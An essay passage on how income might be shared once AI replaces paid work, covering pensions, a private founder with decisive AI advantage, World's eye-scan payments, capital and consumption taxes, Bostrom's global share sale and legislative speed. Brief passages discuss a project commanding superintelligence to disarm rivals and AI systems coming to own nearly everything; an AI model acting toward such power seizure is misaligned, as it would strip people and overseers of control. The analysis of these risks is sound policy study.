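Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they faced a credible threat of revolt. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory but gives little reassurance about the future. Drago and Laine point out that such a ruler could return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might remove the threat of revolt altogether.

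### Pensioners and the power to disrupt

Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little. Trammell and Ho mention the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and think the labour-as-leverage view "may be too fatalistic". They compare redistribution to a game in which each player punishes anyone who breaks the rules. If one rich person cheats on taxes, the others pay for the courts that pursue the cheat, because they would be pursued too if they refused. This arrangement does not require the people who receive the money to be useful.

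However, today's pensioners vote and were once workers themselves. Workers who vote to cut pensions would reduce their own future income and might have to take in an elderly parent. Many disabled and unemployed people also have relatives who work, and anyone with a job could become ill or lose it. In a post-labour economy, few owners would expect to live on a basic income one day, so this self-interested reason to support benefits would mostly disappear.

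The counter-reply does not refute the example of pensioners. They cannot strike, but they are numerous and they vote, so politicians are afraid to offend them. Poor people abroad, who have no vote in rich countries, receive far less. This suggests votes can protect people who do not work, at least while other voters do. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost none of the voters worked, so the example cannot show what would happen in one. Trammell and Ho themselves understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than a game among the wealthy, which a shock could upset.

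Trammell and Patel have a different answer. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may spread this destructive power widely. They give the example of a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this. They want a society to deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in its laws, but too little to bring it down, much as people had to start going to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit.

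In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor revolt only if they expect to gain by it, so a threat is less believable the more it would destroy. A majority that lived on AI income would hurt itself by wrecking the data centres. A lone extremist might not care, which makes the threat more believable. But it would be no more democratic, because strikes and elections favour large numbers, while one person with a dangerous virus could threaten as much harm as a million people. A state would also have good reason to use AI to find such people before they acted. The deliberate version that Trammell and Patel have in mind avoids some of these problems, but owners would have to accept limits on their control of their own machines, which they are more likely to do while they still need workers.

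## The view that a private actor could build the regime

People who can no longer make anyone pay them might still receive an income from someone who chooses to pay. On the private route, that would be the company or founder furthest ahead in AI. A company would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and states could no longer direct it. Its leaders would want to share what they earn, and they would build a system that could find and pay billions of people, who would accept the arrangement.

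All five claims have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The government route also depends on several claims, but a parliament can replace a bad tax law the following year, while the private route may depend on a single decision by one company.

### Governing by default

The first two claims don't require anyone to plan a coup. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone intending it.

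MacAskill assumes that the project can get its AI to follow instructions. Somebody then has to decide whose instructions count when the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If progress is fast enough, the board soon commands a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. MacAskill calls this speculative and thinks it depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. The project could still give its power away, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

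A company able to build the regime would not need a tax office, because it would already own most of what the economy produced. Sharing would depend on how the company spent its income.

However, MacAskill thinks a private company is less likely to end up in this position than a government or a group of governments. A company's own government starts out with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can seize it once the danger becomes obvious. He expects the government would do so, probably in haste. A company could build the regime only if it became too powerful for its government to seize, and companies are still far from that. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company yet earns even 1% of world output.

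### What a founder could do that a parliament could not

A national tax serves the electorate that voted for it. Sanders's fund, if it did reach $7 trillion, could spend $350 billion a year, all of it on Americans. Hadshar counts more than 800 million people living on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. But hardly any of them can vote in the countries where the owners of AI live. A founder with a lead over every state could give these people priority, or pay someone in Nairobi the same as someone in San Francisco.

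A founder could also act faster than a legislature. If take-off lasted a few months, a tax bill might still be in committee when wages collapsed, but a company that had already enrolled people could start paying them as soon as the money came in. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI's old profit cap, which would have kept investors from becoming a new aristocracy, was about as socially responsible as an AI company could get.

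### Whether the founder would want to share

A founder who needs neither voters nor workers can also choose to share nothing. The optimistic view is that sharing would cost such a founder very little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, or roughly $14,000 a year for each person alive. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that most people might end up fine even under an extreme dictatorship, mainly because superintelligence could produce so much. The essay is about governments that monopolise superintelligence, but the reasoning applies equally to a company. Someone that rich would only need to wish other people slightly more good than ill, as most people seem to. Most people look after children and pets, and few give nothing to strangers.

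Absolute rulers have mostly treated their subjects badly, a seemingly decisive objection that optimists answer by saying those rulers were greedy, frightened or badly informed. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have been expensive. Kings who lost power often lost their lives, and officials who feared the king told him what he wanted to hear. Optimists argue that a founder with superintelligent AI would need nobody's labour, would have little to fear, and would have an adviser that knew which policies would cause a famine. With decades to reflect in safety, they suggest, the founder might even become kinder.

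The same history supports a gloomier reading, on which rulers mistreat people who cannot resist, even without an economic reason. Leopold was a constitutional king in Belgium, where his subjects could restrain him, but he ruled the Congo as a tyrant because nobody there could stop him. The young United States had little need for the labour of Native Americans, but it wanted their land and drove them off it. The second example is harder for optimists to explain away, because a founder who needs no workers may still want the land, energy and minerals that eight billion people use. A founder who dislikes criticism could also order the AI to be agreeable, and would then be as badly informed as any king.

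Whether the founder would share depends largely on whether there are rivals. Alexander imagines plutocrats who each rule a colony in space and compete for subjects by offering them better living conditions. They would have a reason to share even without kindness, but only if subjects are worth having. If the rivals want computing power and weapons instead, spending on people puts them at a disadvantage, and the least generous is likely to win. A founder without rivals could be generous without that risk. The optimist therefore has to hope for the most extreme concentration of power, which would also do the most damage if the optimist were wrong about the founder.

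Even optimists concede that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. The average person's goodwill is therefore weak evidence that the regime's founder would be benevolent, and nobody could vote out a bad founder.

The three richest men today are together worth over $1 trillion, according to Hadshar, enough on paper to give those 800 million people another $3 a day for just over a year. None of them has done it, which shows that great wealth does not reliably make people very generous. But it would take nearly everything they own, so their behaviour doesn't show what people would do if, like the founder in the optimist's story, they could give that much from a tiny share of their wealth.

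### World's attempt at the machinery

A willing founder would still have to identify each person once, get money to them and settle disputes. The nearest thing to a trial is World, formerly Worldcoin, an identity and cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded. At launch, the project planned to scan people's eyes and then send them recurring grants of cryptocurrency as a universal basic income, because AI might put them out of work (Fortune, 2023). The company's aims went beyond payments, since it also hoped to support global democratic processes (Citation Needed, *Worldcoin*).

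Any scheme that pays per person gives people a reason to enrol twice. States guard against this with birth certificates and identity numbers. World uses the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not signed up before. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a later addition: an app compares a live selfie with the Orb's picture, which is stored on the user's phone. World now sells this to employers who want to keep deepfakes out of video calls, but it could also confirm that the person collecting a payment is the one who enrolled. A permanent income would also require somebody to record births and deaths.

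The Orb had enrolled about 17.9 million people by April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A press release from a company that holds the token, which AAP (2026) carried in July, put the number at more than 18 million, with more than 39 million having joined the network in some form. World's target was 1 billion verified users, according to TechSpot. It has verified less than 2% of that number, or about 0.2% of the world's population.

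The payments were small. According to Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI*, the average user had received around 50 tokens in all, worth close to $600 at the token's peak price and about $50 when the article appeared. At the July 2026 price of $0.36, they were worth $18. Altman's earlier basic income trial paid $1,000 a month. Blockworks valued all the grants at up to $1.61 billion when people received them, which would not cover one day of $3 payments to the world's 800 million poorest people.

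World paid its grants in its own token, so a grant was worth only what someone else would pay for it. Torpey complained in 2021 that people with no use for the tokens would sell them at once, and by October 2026 the price was about 95% below its peak. This counts more against World's way of raising money than against private schemes in general, because World had no AI income to share. A company that ran most of the economy could pay people in dollars, or directly in food, housing and computing power.

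Disputes caused World the most trouble, and states settled them. In Kenya, more than 350,000 people signed up within a week of the launch, for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (then about $50), according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*. That is fairly good evidence that people would accept an income from a private actor. Civil society groups went to court in August 2023 and won in May 2025. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that the companies behind World had collected scans without registering, had carried on after the data regulator told them to restrict their work, and had induced people to consent by offering tokens. Local agents had often accepted the terms on users' behalf.

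Late in the case, the companies objected that nobody had properly served them with court papers abroad. The judge dismissed this, since they had agents and lawyers in Kenya, and ordered them to destroy the data. Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion. A company that scans eyes in a country needs people and equipment there, and the state can reach them. Several other governments did so, as Torpey recounts:

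| Place | Date | Action against World |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Blocked it |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Ordered it to stop collecting data |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Ordered it to delete the data |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspended it |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Ordered it to cease and desist |

World has largely given up on paying people to join. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that it is winding down growth through tokens and betting on paid identity checks instead. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reports that its parent company will now concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A private founder was attractive mainly because it could pay people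 whom no rich electorate would pay. But World needed revenue, so it turned to countries where it might find paying customers.

A company that had become more powerful than states would need neither customers nor permission, and could succeed where World failed. But no court could order it to delete data. If it wrongly cut someone off, or a thief took over their account, the company would judge any complaint against itself.

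### Consent when the alternative is nothing

The Philippine regulator's objection to World's paid eye scans would also apply to a company's basic income. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists "undue influence" among the regulator's grounds. The regulator also said, as quoted by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), that consent compromised by the lure of payment "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice". This objection becomes stronger when the recipients are poorer and the payment is larger. Everyone in the world might sign up for a company's basic income without agreeing that the company should rule.

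States attach conditions to benefits too, but in a democracy voters can change them. A company's board answers to its shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. MacAskill adds that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power, and that a chief executive with an obedient AI might ignore the board. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* calls extreme concentration of power unfair in itself and notes that it often comes about illegitimately, for instance through a coup.

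The best reply is that outcomes matter more than consent when people would otherwise get nothing. Suppose take-off has been fast, a founder is already stronger than every government, and no state can tax the founder's company. Refusing its payments on principle would not restore democracy, and people would go hungry. By Hadshar's count, almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so most of the world has little democratic consent to lose. Many people might not object. MacAskill cites a survey across 24 countries in which 64% of respondents saw rule by a strong leader or the army as a good option for their country, although the figure was only 31% in the countries he thinks most likely to join an international AGI project.

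This is a good reason to accept the money once the company is in charge, but a poor reason to let it take charge, because until then a government might still tax AI income instead. A founder who wants to outgrow the state in order to feed people would be helping to cause the government failure that is supposed to justify the plan.

A single ruler would not clearly produce better outcomes, either. *The value of moral diversity* sets aside fairness and legitimacy and estimates how many people should hold power if the only aim is a future close to the best possible. Its estimate is roughly 10,000 to a million, assuming that they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. That is far fewer people than a democracy would include, but far more than a founder and a board. A founder who took the result seriously could pay everyone immediately and then hand control of the AI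 to a much larger group.

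## The view that AI income should stay with its owners

Governments and benevolent founders would both give people money to spend. Opponents object that owners would otherwise have used much of that money to build more machines. The venture capitalist Garry Tan, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Dos Capital* (2026), replied to Trammell and Patel that open markets work far better than redistribution. Most of the other critics would accept a light tax or a tax on luxuries, and object mainly to heavy taxes on capital and to governments seizing shares.

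### Growth that depends on saving

In today's economy, a country that saves less ends up poorer, but it does not grow more slowly for ever. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the last, so long-run growth comes from better technology. In the textbook model with a capital share of one third, a permanent fall in saving from 30% to 20% of income eventually leaves output about 18% lower than it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes the economist Tom Holden, who says that capital taxes now have "only level effects" but would reduce the growth rate itself if capital were essentially the only input.

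The simplest model of such an economy is Y = AK, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is the yearly output from each unit of machines. If people save a share s of output and turn it into new machines, the economy grows at a rate of s times A. Suppose $100 of machines produce $50 a year, so that A is 0.5. If people save 30% of output, the economy grows by 15% a year. A tax that cuts saving to 20% cuts growth by a third, to 10%. After 50 years, output would be about 1,080 times its starting level without the tax and 117 times with it. If 5% of the machines also wear out each year, the tax cuts growth by half, from 10% to 5%.

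Trammell and Patel concede this drawback, but would tax capital anyway because they see no other way to stop wealth from concentrating. They would rely on inheritance taxes, since people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had not expected to die with. Mowshowitz questions this reliance on inheritance taxes because he doubts that the very rich would still die.

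The argument that taxing AI income would slow growth is weaker if the state invests the revenue. A wealth fund could keep total saving unchanged by buying new machines with it. Growth also doesn't help people who have neither wages nor capital unless someone shares the proceeds with them.

Still, even people who live on transfers have a reason to want a low tax. In the example above, without wear, if the tax comes entirely out of saving, output grows 10% a year with a tax of 10% of output and 14% a year with a tax of 2%. The 2% tax funds smaller transfers for the first 45 years and larger ones from then on. Someone who has just lost a job would probably choose the 10% tax.

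### Taxing what owners spend

A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would avoid most of the disincentive to invest that a tax on capital income creates. Trammell and Patel added this option to their essay in January 2026, in a note for economists. Suppose the tax takes a fifth of all spending and machines return 10% a year. An owner with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so the reward for waiting is still 10%. A 50% tax on capital income would cut that reward to 5%. The consumption tax shifts consumption from owners to other people, but investors can build as many data centres as before. This works only if owners expect the rate to stay the same, because they would hurry to spend before an increase.

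Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax that funds a basic income reduces after-tax income inequality, even though recipients also pay the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also favour taxing consumption for now, and compare taxing computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax the accumulation of AI capital only later, if AI systems came to run firms by themselves and reinvested most of what they earned. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, suggests higher taxes on good houses, paintings and yachts.

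However, owners who spend little would pay little. A 20% tax on their spending would raise 10% of national income if they spend half of that income, but only 1% if they spend 5% of it. Even 1% could be plenty in a vastly richer economy. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort, if somebody could enforce it.

The flat tax would not stop wealth from concentrating, though, and Trammell and Patel say that one group would eventually own nearly everything under it. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders could do more, but they expect it to slow growth much as a capital tax does. The flat tax is therefore a good way to keep people fed, but it does little to address fears about what owners could do with their power.

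### Why investors distrust a one-time levy

Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot undo the investment. A surprise tax on AI companies could therefore take existing wealth without discouraging future investment, as long as investors believed the tax would never be repeated.

Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why a government might break a promise not to tax capital. The paper uses two economic models in which people save in one period and live on their savings in the next. Before anyone has saved, a government that wants the best for everyone should promise not to tax capital. Once people have saved, the same government should take all the savings and share them equally, because the tax can no longer affect how much people saved. The promise is time-inconsistent, meaning that the government has a good reason to make it and later a good reason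 to break it. Savers who foresee this will save less. An investor who sees a one-in-five chance of losing half of a stake expects to lose a tenth of it on average, which may be more than a year's profit.

American history gives this fear some support. Congress imposed a one-time property tax in 1798, during a conflict with France, and in 1802 it abolished the offices that administered such taxes. After war with Britain broke out in 1812, Congress levied another one-time property tax in 1813, then an annual one from 1815 that it later repealed. The Hoover Institution's *Budget & Spending* (2026) put "one-time" in quotation marks when discussing California's proposed 5% tax on billionaires.

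The best counter-example is Japan, which took up to 90% of the largest fortunes in 1946 and 1947, and an economic miracle followed. Hemel suggests that people believed the levy was exceptional because it followed a once-in-generations upheaval and had the backing of the occupying Allies. The end of paid work might seem just as exceptional, but Japan's levy also left little at the top to take a second time. Sanders's bill, which also calls its tax one-time, would leave half of each AI company in private hands. That half could soon be worth more than the whole company had been, so a later Congress would be tempted to tax it again.

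Low taxes might not reassure investors. Hemel argues that when inequality keeps rising, owners may expect an angry public to seize their wealth, and so may invest less. He calls this the "shadow tax of inequality". A moderate tax that started early could make property safer and even encourage investment. Hemel presents this as a possibility, since nobody knows how much inequality a democracy will tolerate.

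Governments have also found a way to tax existing wealth without alarming investors. When a country introduces a value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that firms collect at each stage of production, existing savings buy less. Hemel's example is Elon Musk, who had about $200 billion at the time. If a VAT took a fifth of spending, his fortune would buy only $160 billion worth of goods, just as if the state had taken a fifth of it. Every advanced industrial country except the United States has introduced a VAT, and investors did not conclude that widespread confiscation would follow. A switch to taxing consumption would therefore tax fortunes made before the switch, provided that their owners eventually spent them.

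### Whether workers would pay the tax

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says he thinks Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. He accepts that AI may raise the capital share, but says that labour's share can fall to zero in only two ways. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that no task remained in which a human had even a comparative advantage. Or capital could keep growing for ever while wages did not keep up. In the second case, the return on new machines would always have to cover depreciation and whatever savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so Albrecht puts depreciation on advanced AI hardware at perhaps 30% a year. If savers demanded another 3% for waiting, each new machine would have to return 33% a year, however many already existed. If returns ever fell below that, the capital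 share might settle at 70% or 80%.

This is a fair warning against treating a labour share of zero as inevitable, but the 33% hurdle is less of an obstacle than it looks. A chip that loses value because a better one has appeared still does as much computing as before. The same progress lets next year's savings buy better chips, which raises the return on new investment. The case for sharing also does not depend on a labour share of zero, since many people might have no wages even at a capital share of 80%.

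Albrecht's argument about who bears the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax. If the government takes half of capital income, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 8% before tax. They will build fewer machines, so each worker will have less equipment and wages will fall. In the long run, owners still earn 4% and workers bear the cost of the tax. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

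A capital tax can reduce wages, which is a good reason to tax consumption before capital while most people still live on wages. This reason matters less as wages disappear. Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht asks how easily machines can replace workers in a world where they already have. People without wages cannot lose them to a capital tax, so the tax harms them by slowing growth, which reduces later payments.

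### Property rights need a protector

Mowshowitz's main objection applies to owners as much as to those who want to tax them. Trammell and Patel assume, mostly without saying so, that property rights last indefinitely, that humans go on owning most of the capital, and that a human government can still collect taxes. Mowshowitz finds this absurd in a world of AI systems far more capable than people. He expects that such systems would make the best investments and end up with nearly everything if they could own property, and would find it hard to do business if they could not. He also points out that a heavy wealth tax would itself weaken property rights.

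If he is right, owners cannot assume that they will keep AI income just because nobody taxes it. They need a state, or something equally strong, to protect their claims. People who want to share the income need one too. A state that could protect a claim to a robot factory could probably also tax the factory.

Mowshowitz does not think inequality is wrong in itself. He would happily let someone else own a galaxy if he and his family had long, rich lives. But he accepts that people have good reason to fear great wealth, because it turns into power. He also accepts that those without capital would starve if everything were left to markets.

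### Selling shares to the world

A government that wants more people to own AI could help them buy shares instead of taking shares from others. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world. In one version, a single American company issues three kinds of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could limit the other two kinds to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and give some of the 1,000-vote shares to its founders. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

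Under Bostrom's proposal, the American government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Because the promise might not be enough, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Several foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending a signal. Bostrom hopes that politicians and wealthy people who had invested in the company would defend it, and that rival countries with a stake would feel less need to race against it. Governments could still tax its profits in the ordinary way.

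He argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. If the United States took over AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership in general is 0.90 to 0.92. Within the United States, however, nationalisation on those terms would be more equal, because everyone would get the same stake, while a share sale would mostly favour people who already have money.

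People without savings could not buy AI shares. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If AI shares rose fiftyfold, someone who had invested $10,000 would have $500,000 and could draw $20,000 a year at 4%, while someone who had invested $100 could draw $200 a year. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small deposits more freely and pushing fast-growing firms to list on the stock market, but these changes would also help only people with some savings.

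Bostrom admits that people would not have an equal opportunity to buy shares, but argues that poor people might have even less influence over a private company or another country's national project. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations buy shares for them. Like the optimists about a generous founder, he suggests that one very rich owner could provide for everyone, though he is unsure how people would behave after such a change.

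Public purchases are the most practical of these ideas. By Sanders's figures, the American government could buy a tenth of the AI industry for about $1.4 trillion. If it borrowed the money at 5%, it would pay $70 billion a year in interest. The public would share in any gains, taxpayers would bear any losses, and no owner would be forced to give up shares. But the government would have to buy before investors had priced in most of the gains.

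Some critics quoted in *Open global investment comparisons and critique* doubt that even the United States could credibly promise not to nationalise AGI. Bostrom replies that investors still trust it enough to buy its bonds. But repaying an ordinary debt is a much easier promise to keep than leaving the most valuable company in history alone. The AI researcher Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward founders and early investors for work that put everyone in danger. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish them financially and retroactively for following the incentives of the time. He would accept higher taxes, as long as the rates did not approach 100%.

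The protections could also obstruct an ordinary tax. Foreign governments with the power to switch off the data centres would have to decide whether a tax of one third was confiscatory, and some of them would be large shareholders. A state that wanted both worldwide investment and a share of AI income for its people would do better to set the tax before giving foreign governments that power.

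## Can governments legislate as fast as AI advances?

Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. That delay would matter little if AI needed decades to advance, but AI seems to be advancing much faster than that inside the leading AI companies. Its effect on jobs is still small. Legislatures have taken anywhere from a few days to most of a decade to act.

### The speed of AI research

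OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, systems that work through long tasks by themselves, finish the research tasks that the company delegates to them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

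Automating AI research matters more to this question than automating most office work, because it brings the next model sooner. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. At that rate, models would improve as much during a four-year parliamentary debate as they previously did in more than seven years.

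The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that in 2027 AI systems will probably become so good at research that a company would prefer them to the best human team in the world. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

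These forecasts rely heavily on one assessment of one company. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But in August 2026, even their most aggressive model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer for November at less than 4%.

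But legislatures could be too slow even if AI arrives much later than forecast. The next Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029, and AI that can do all office work might arrive halfway through its term. Even if it took three times as long, that would still be less time than the global minimum tax on large companies took to go from a first outline to taking effect.

### Why job losses lag behind

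Outside the AI companies, researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records and found no economy-wide loss of work. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.

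French evidence shows a similar but milder effect. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Canadian evidence suggests that AI is not to blame for weaker hiring. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whatever a job's exposure to AI. A newer study by the same agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests another cause. In the United States,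 *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Opponents of new taxes on AI could cite almost any of these studies.

Even when laboratories make rapid progress, firms need time to turn a capable model into a smaller payroll. In a Banque de France survey (Genre and Parpais, 2026), 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Agents are spreading later than chatbots did. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by June 2026, up from almost none the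 previous August.

Most jobs also include something AI still does badly, so a firm that automates nine tasks out of ten still needs someone for the tenth. It may need fewer people, but it can shrink by hiring less, as Drago and Laine expect. If 15% of the staff at a 1,000-person firm leave each year and the firm replaces only half of them, it will have about 680 staff after five years without any layoffs. The Bank of Canada found a similar pattern in occupations highly exposed to AI, where the risk of unemployment rose mainly because people had more trouble finding work. Job losses and resignations stayed roughly level with those in other occupations.

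This makes the unemployment rate a poor warning signal for a plan such as Anthropic's. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. When Fairlie and Wu included such people, the unemployment rate for recent graduates rose by nearly two percentage points.

The lag between what AI can do and what firms use it for helps workers by postponing hardship, but it also postpones the anger that would be needed to pass a tax on owners. The wider this gap grows, the more jobs could be lost at once when firms catch up.

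### How long governments have taken

A government needs time to make a decision and more time to carry it out. The US pandemic payments show how much these two periods can differ. Congress approved three rounds, worth up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per eligible adult. The table compares these payments with two taxes on companies.

| Measure | Time to decide | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| First US payment | 8 days, from the Senate draft (19 March 2020) to law (27 March) | About 15 days to the first deposits |
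| Second US payment | 7 months, from the first House vote (15 May 2020) to law (27 December) | 2 days to the first deposits |
| Third US payment | 8 weeks, from President Biden's proposal (14 January 2021) to law (11 March) | Less than a week to the first deposits |
| UK windfall tax on oil and gas profits | 6 months, from the opposition's proposal (January 2022) to law (July) | Covered profits from 26 May, before the law had passed |
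| Global minimum tax, in the European Union | Almost 4 years, from the first outline (January 2019) to an EU directive (December 2022) | 1 year until it applied; 3.5 years to the first returns (June 2026) |

The first payment was quick partly because the shock was obvious. New American claims for unemployment benefit rose from under 300,000 in one week to about 3 million in the next, and the Senate passed the law by 96 votes to none. The government also borrowed the money, so nobody had to pay for it at the time. By the second round, officials had a working system and could pay within two days, but the parties had spent seven months arguing over whether to pay and how much.

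Even the first round of payments missed people, because the Internal Revenue Service worked mainly from tax returns and benefit records and could easily overlook someone too poor to file a return. In September 2020 it wrote to about nine million people who might be owed a payment and had not claimed one. This problem would get worse in a post-labour economy, because people without wages have less reason to file returns. A payment list built from tax records would go out of date just as more people came to depend on it.

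The minimum tax took so long because many governments had to agree. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran the talks, and 136 countries and territories had signed up by October 2021. EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and Poland and then Hungary held up the EU's minimum tax law for much of 2022. Counting from January 2019 also understates how long it took, because the wider talks on tax avoidance by multinationals had begun in 2013.

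States can tax quickly as well as pay quickly. The British windfall tax took money from unwilling companies within months. It applied to oil and gas fields that could not leave the country, the companies already filed special returns, and the government had a large majority. A national tax on data centres might be equally fast. A tax on AI profits that companies can book in another country would probably be slower, like the minimum tax.

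If collection is slow, a government could start paying at once and borrow until the tax arrives, as the United States did in 2020. But borrowing to fund a transfer of 30% of national income each year would add debt equal to 120% of a year's national income over four years, before interest and assuming no growth. Rapid growth would make the debt easier to carry. The state would borrow largely from the owners of AI, who would have most of the savings, so it would owe money to the people it was trying to tax.

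### What a delay costs

The damage from a delay depends on how quickly AI income grows. If AI income doubles every year, then after a four-year delay the state faces owners with 16 times the income they had when debate began. If it doubles every five years, their income is about 1.7 times as large after the same delay. In general, income grows by a factor of 2^(d/g), where d is the delay and g is the doubling time.

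| Delay | AI income doubles every year | AI income doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 years | 16 times | 1.7 times |
| 7.5 years | 181 times | 2.8 times |

The starting point also matters. If AI income starts at 1% of national income and doubles every year while all other income stays level, it will be about 14% of the total after four years, which is large but perhaps still manageable for a state that taxes everyone else. If it starts at 10%, it will be about 64%, and the owners, who were once one interest group among many, will receive most of the country's income.

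Waiting has an advantage if revenue is the only concern. If a 32% tax on AI income would pay for a given transfer today, a 2% tax would pay for it when AI income is 16 times larger. Owners who cared only about money might accept the lower rate more readily. The case against waiting therefore rests on power, because owners may by then be strong enough to refuse even the lower tax.

### Laws that start by themselves

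For example, a law passed now could raise capital taxes automatically once labour's share of income fell below 50%, or once AI companies' combined profits exceeded 5% of national income. Such a trigger law might be easier to pass than an immediate tax, because legislators who doubt that AI will have such large effects would expect the increase never to take effect.

American unemployment insurance has worked partly this way since 1970, with benefits lasting longer when unemployment in a state passes a threshold, without a new vote. But the trigger also required unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years, so in the long slump after 2008 the extra benefits were about to stop in states where unemployment was still high. In December 2010, Congress had to let states compare with the previous three years instead. A trigger for AI taxes should therefore use a fixed level, because a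 comparison with recent years would fail if labour's share fell and then stayed low.

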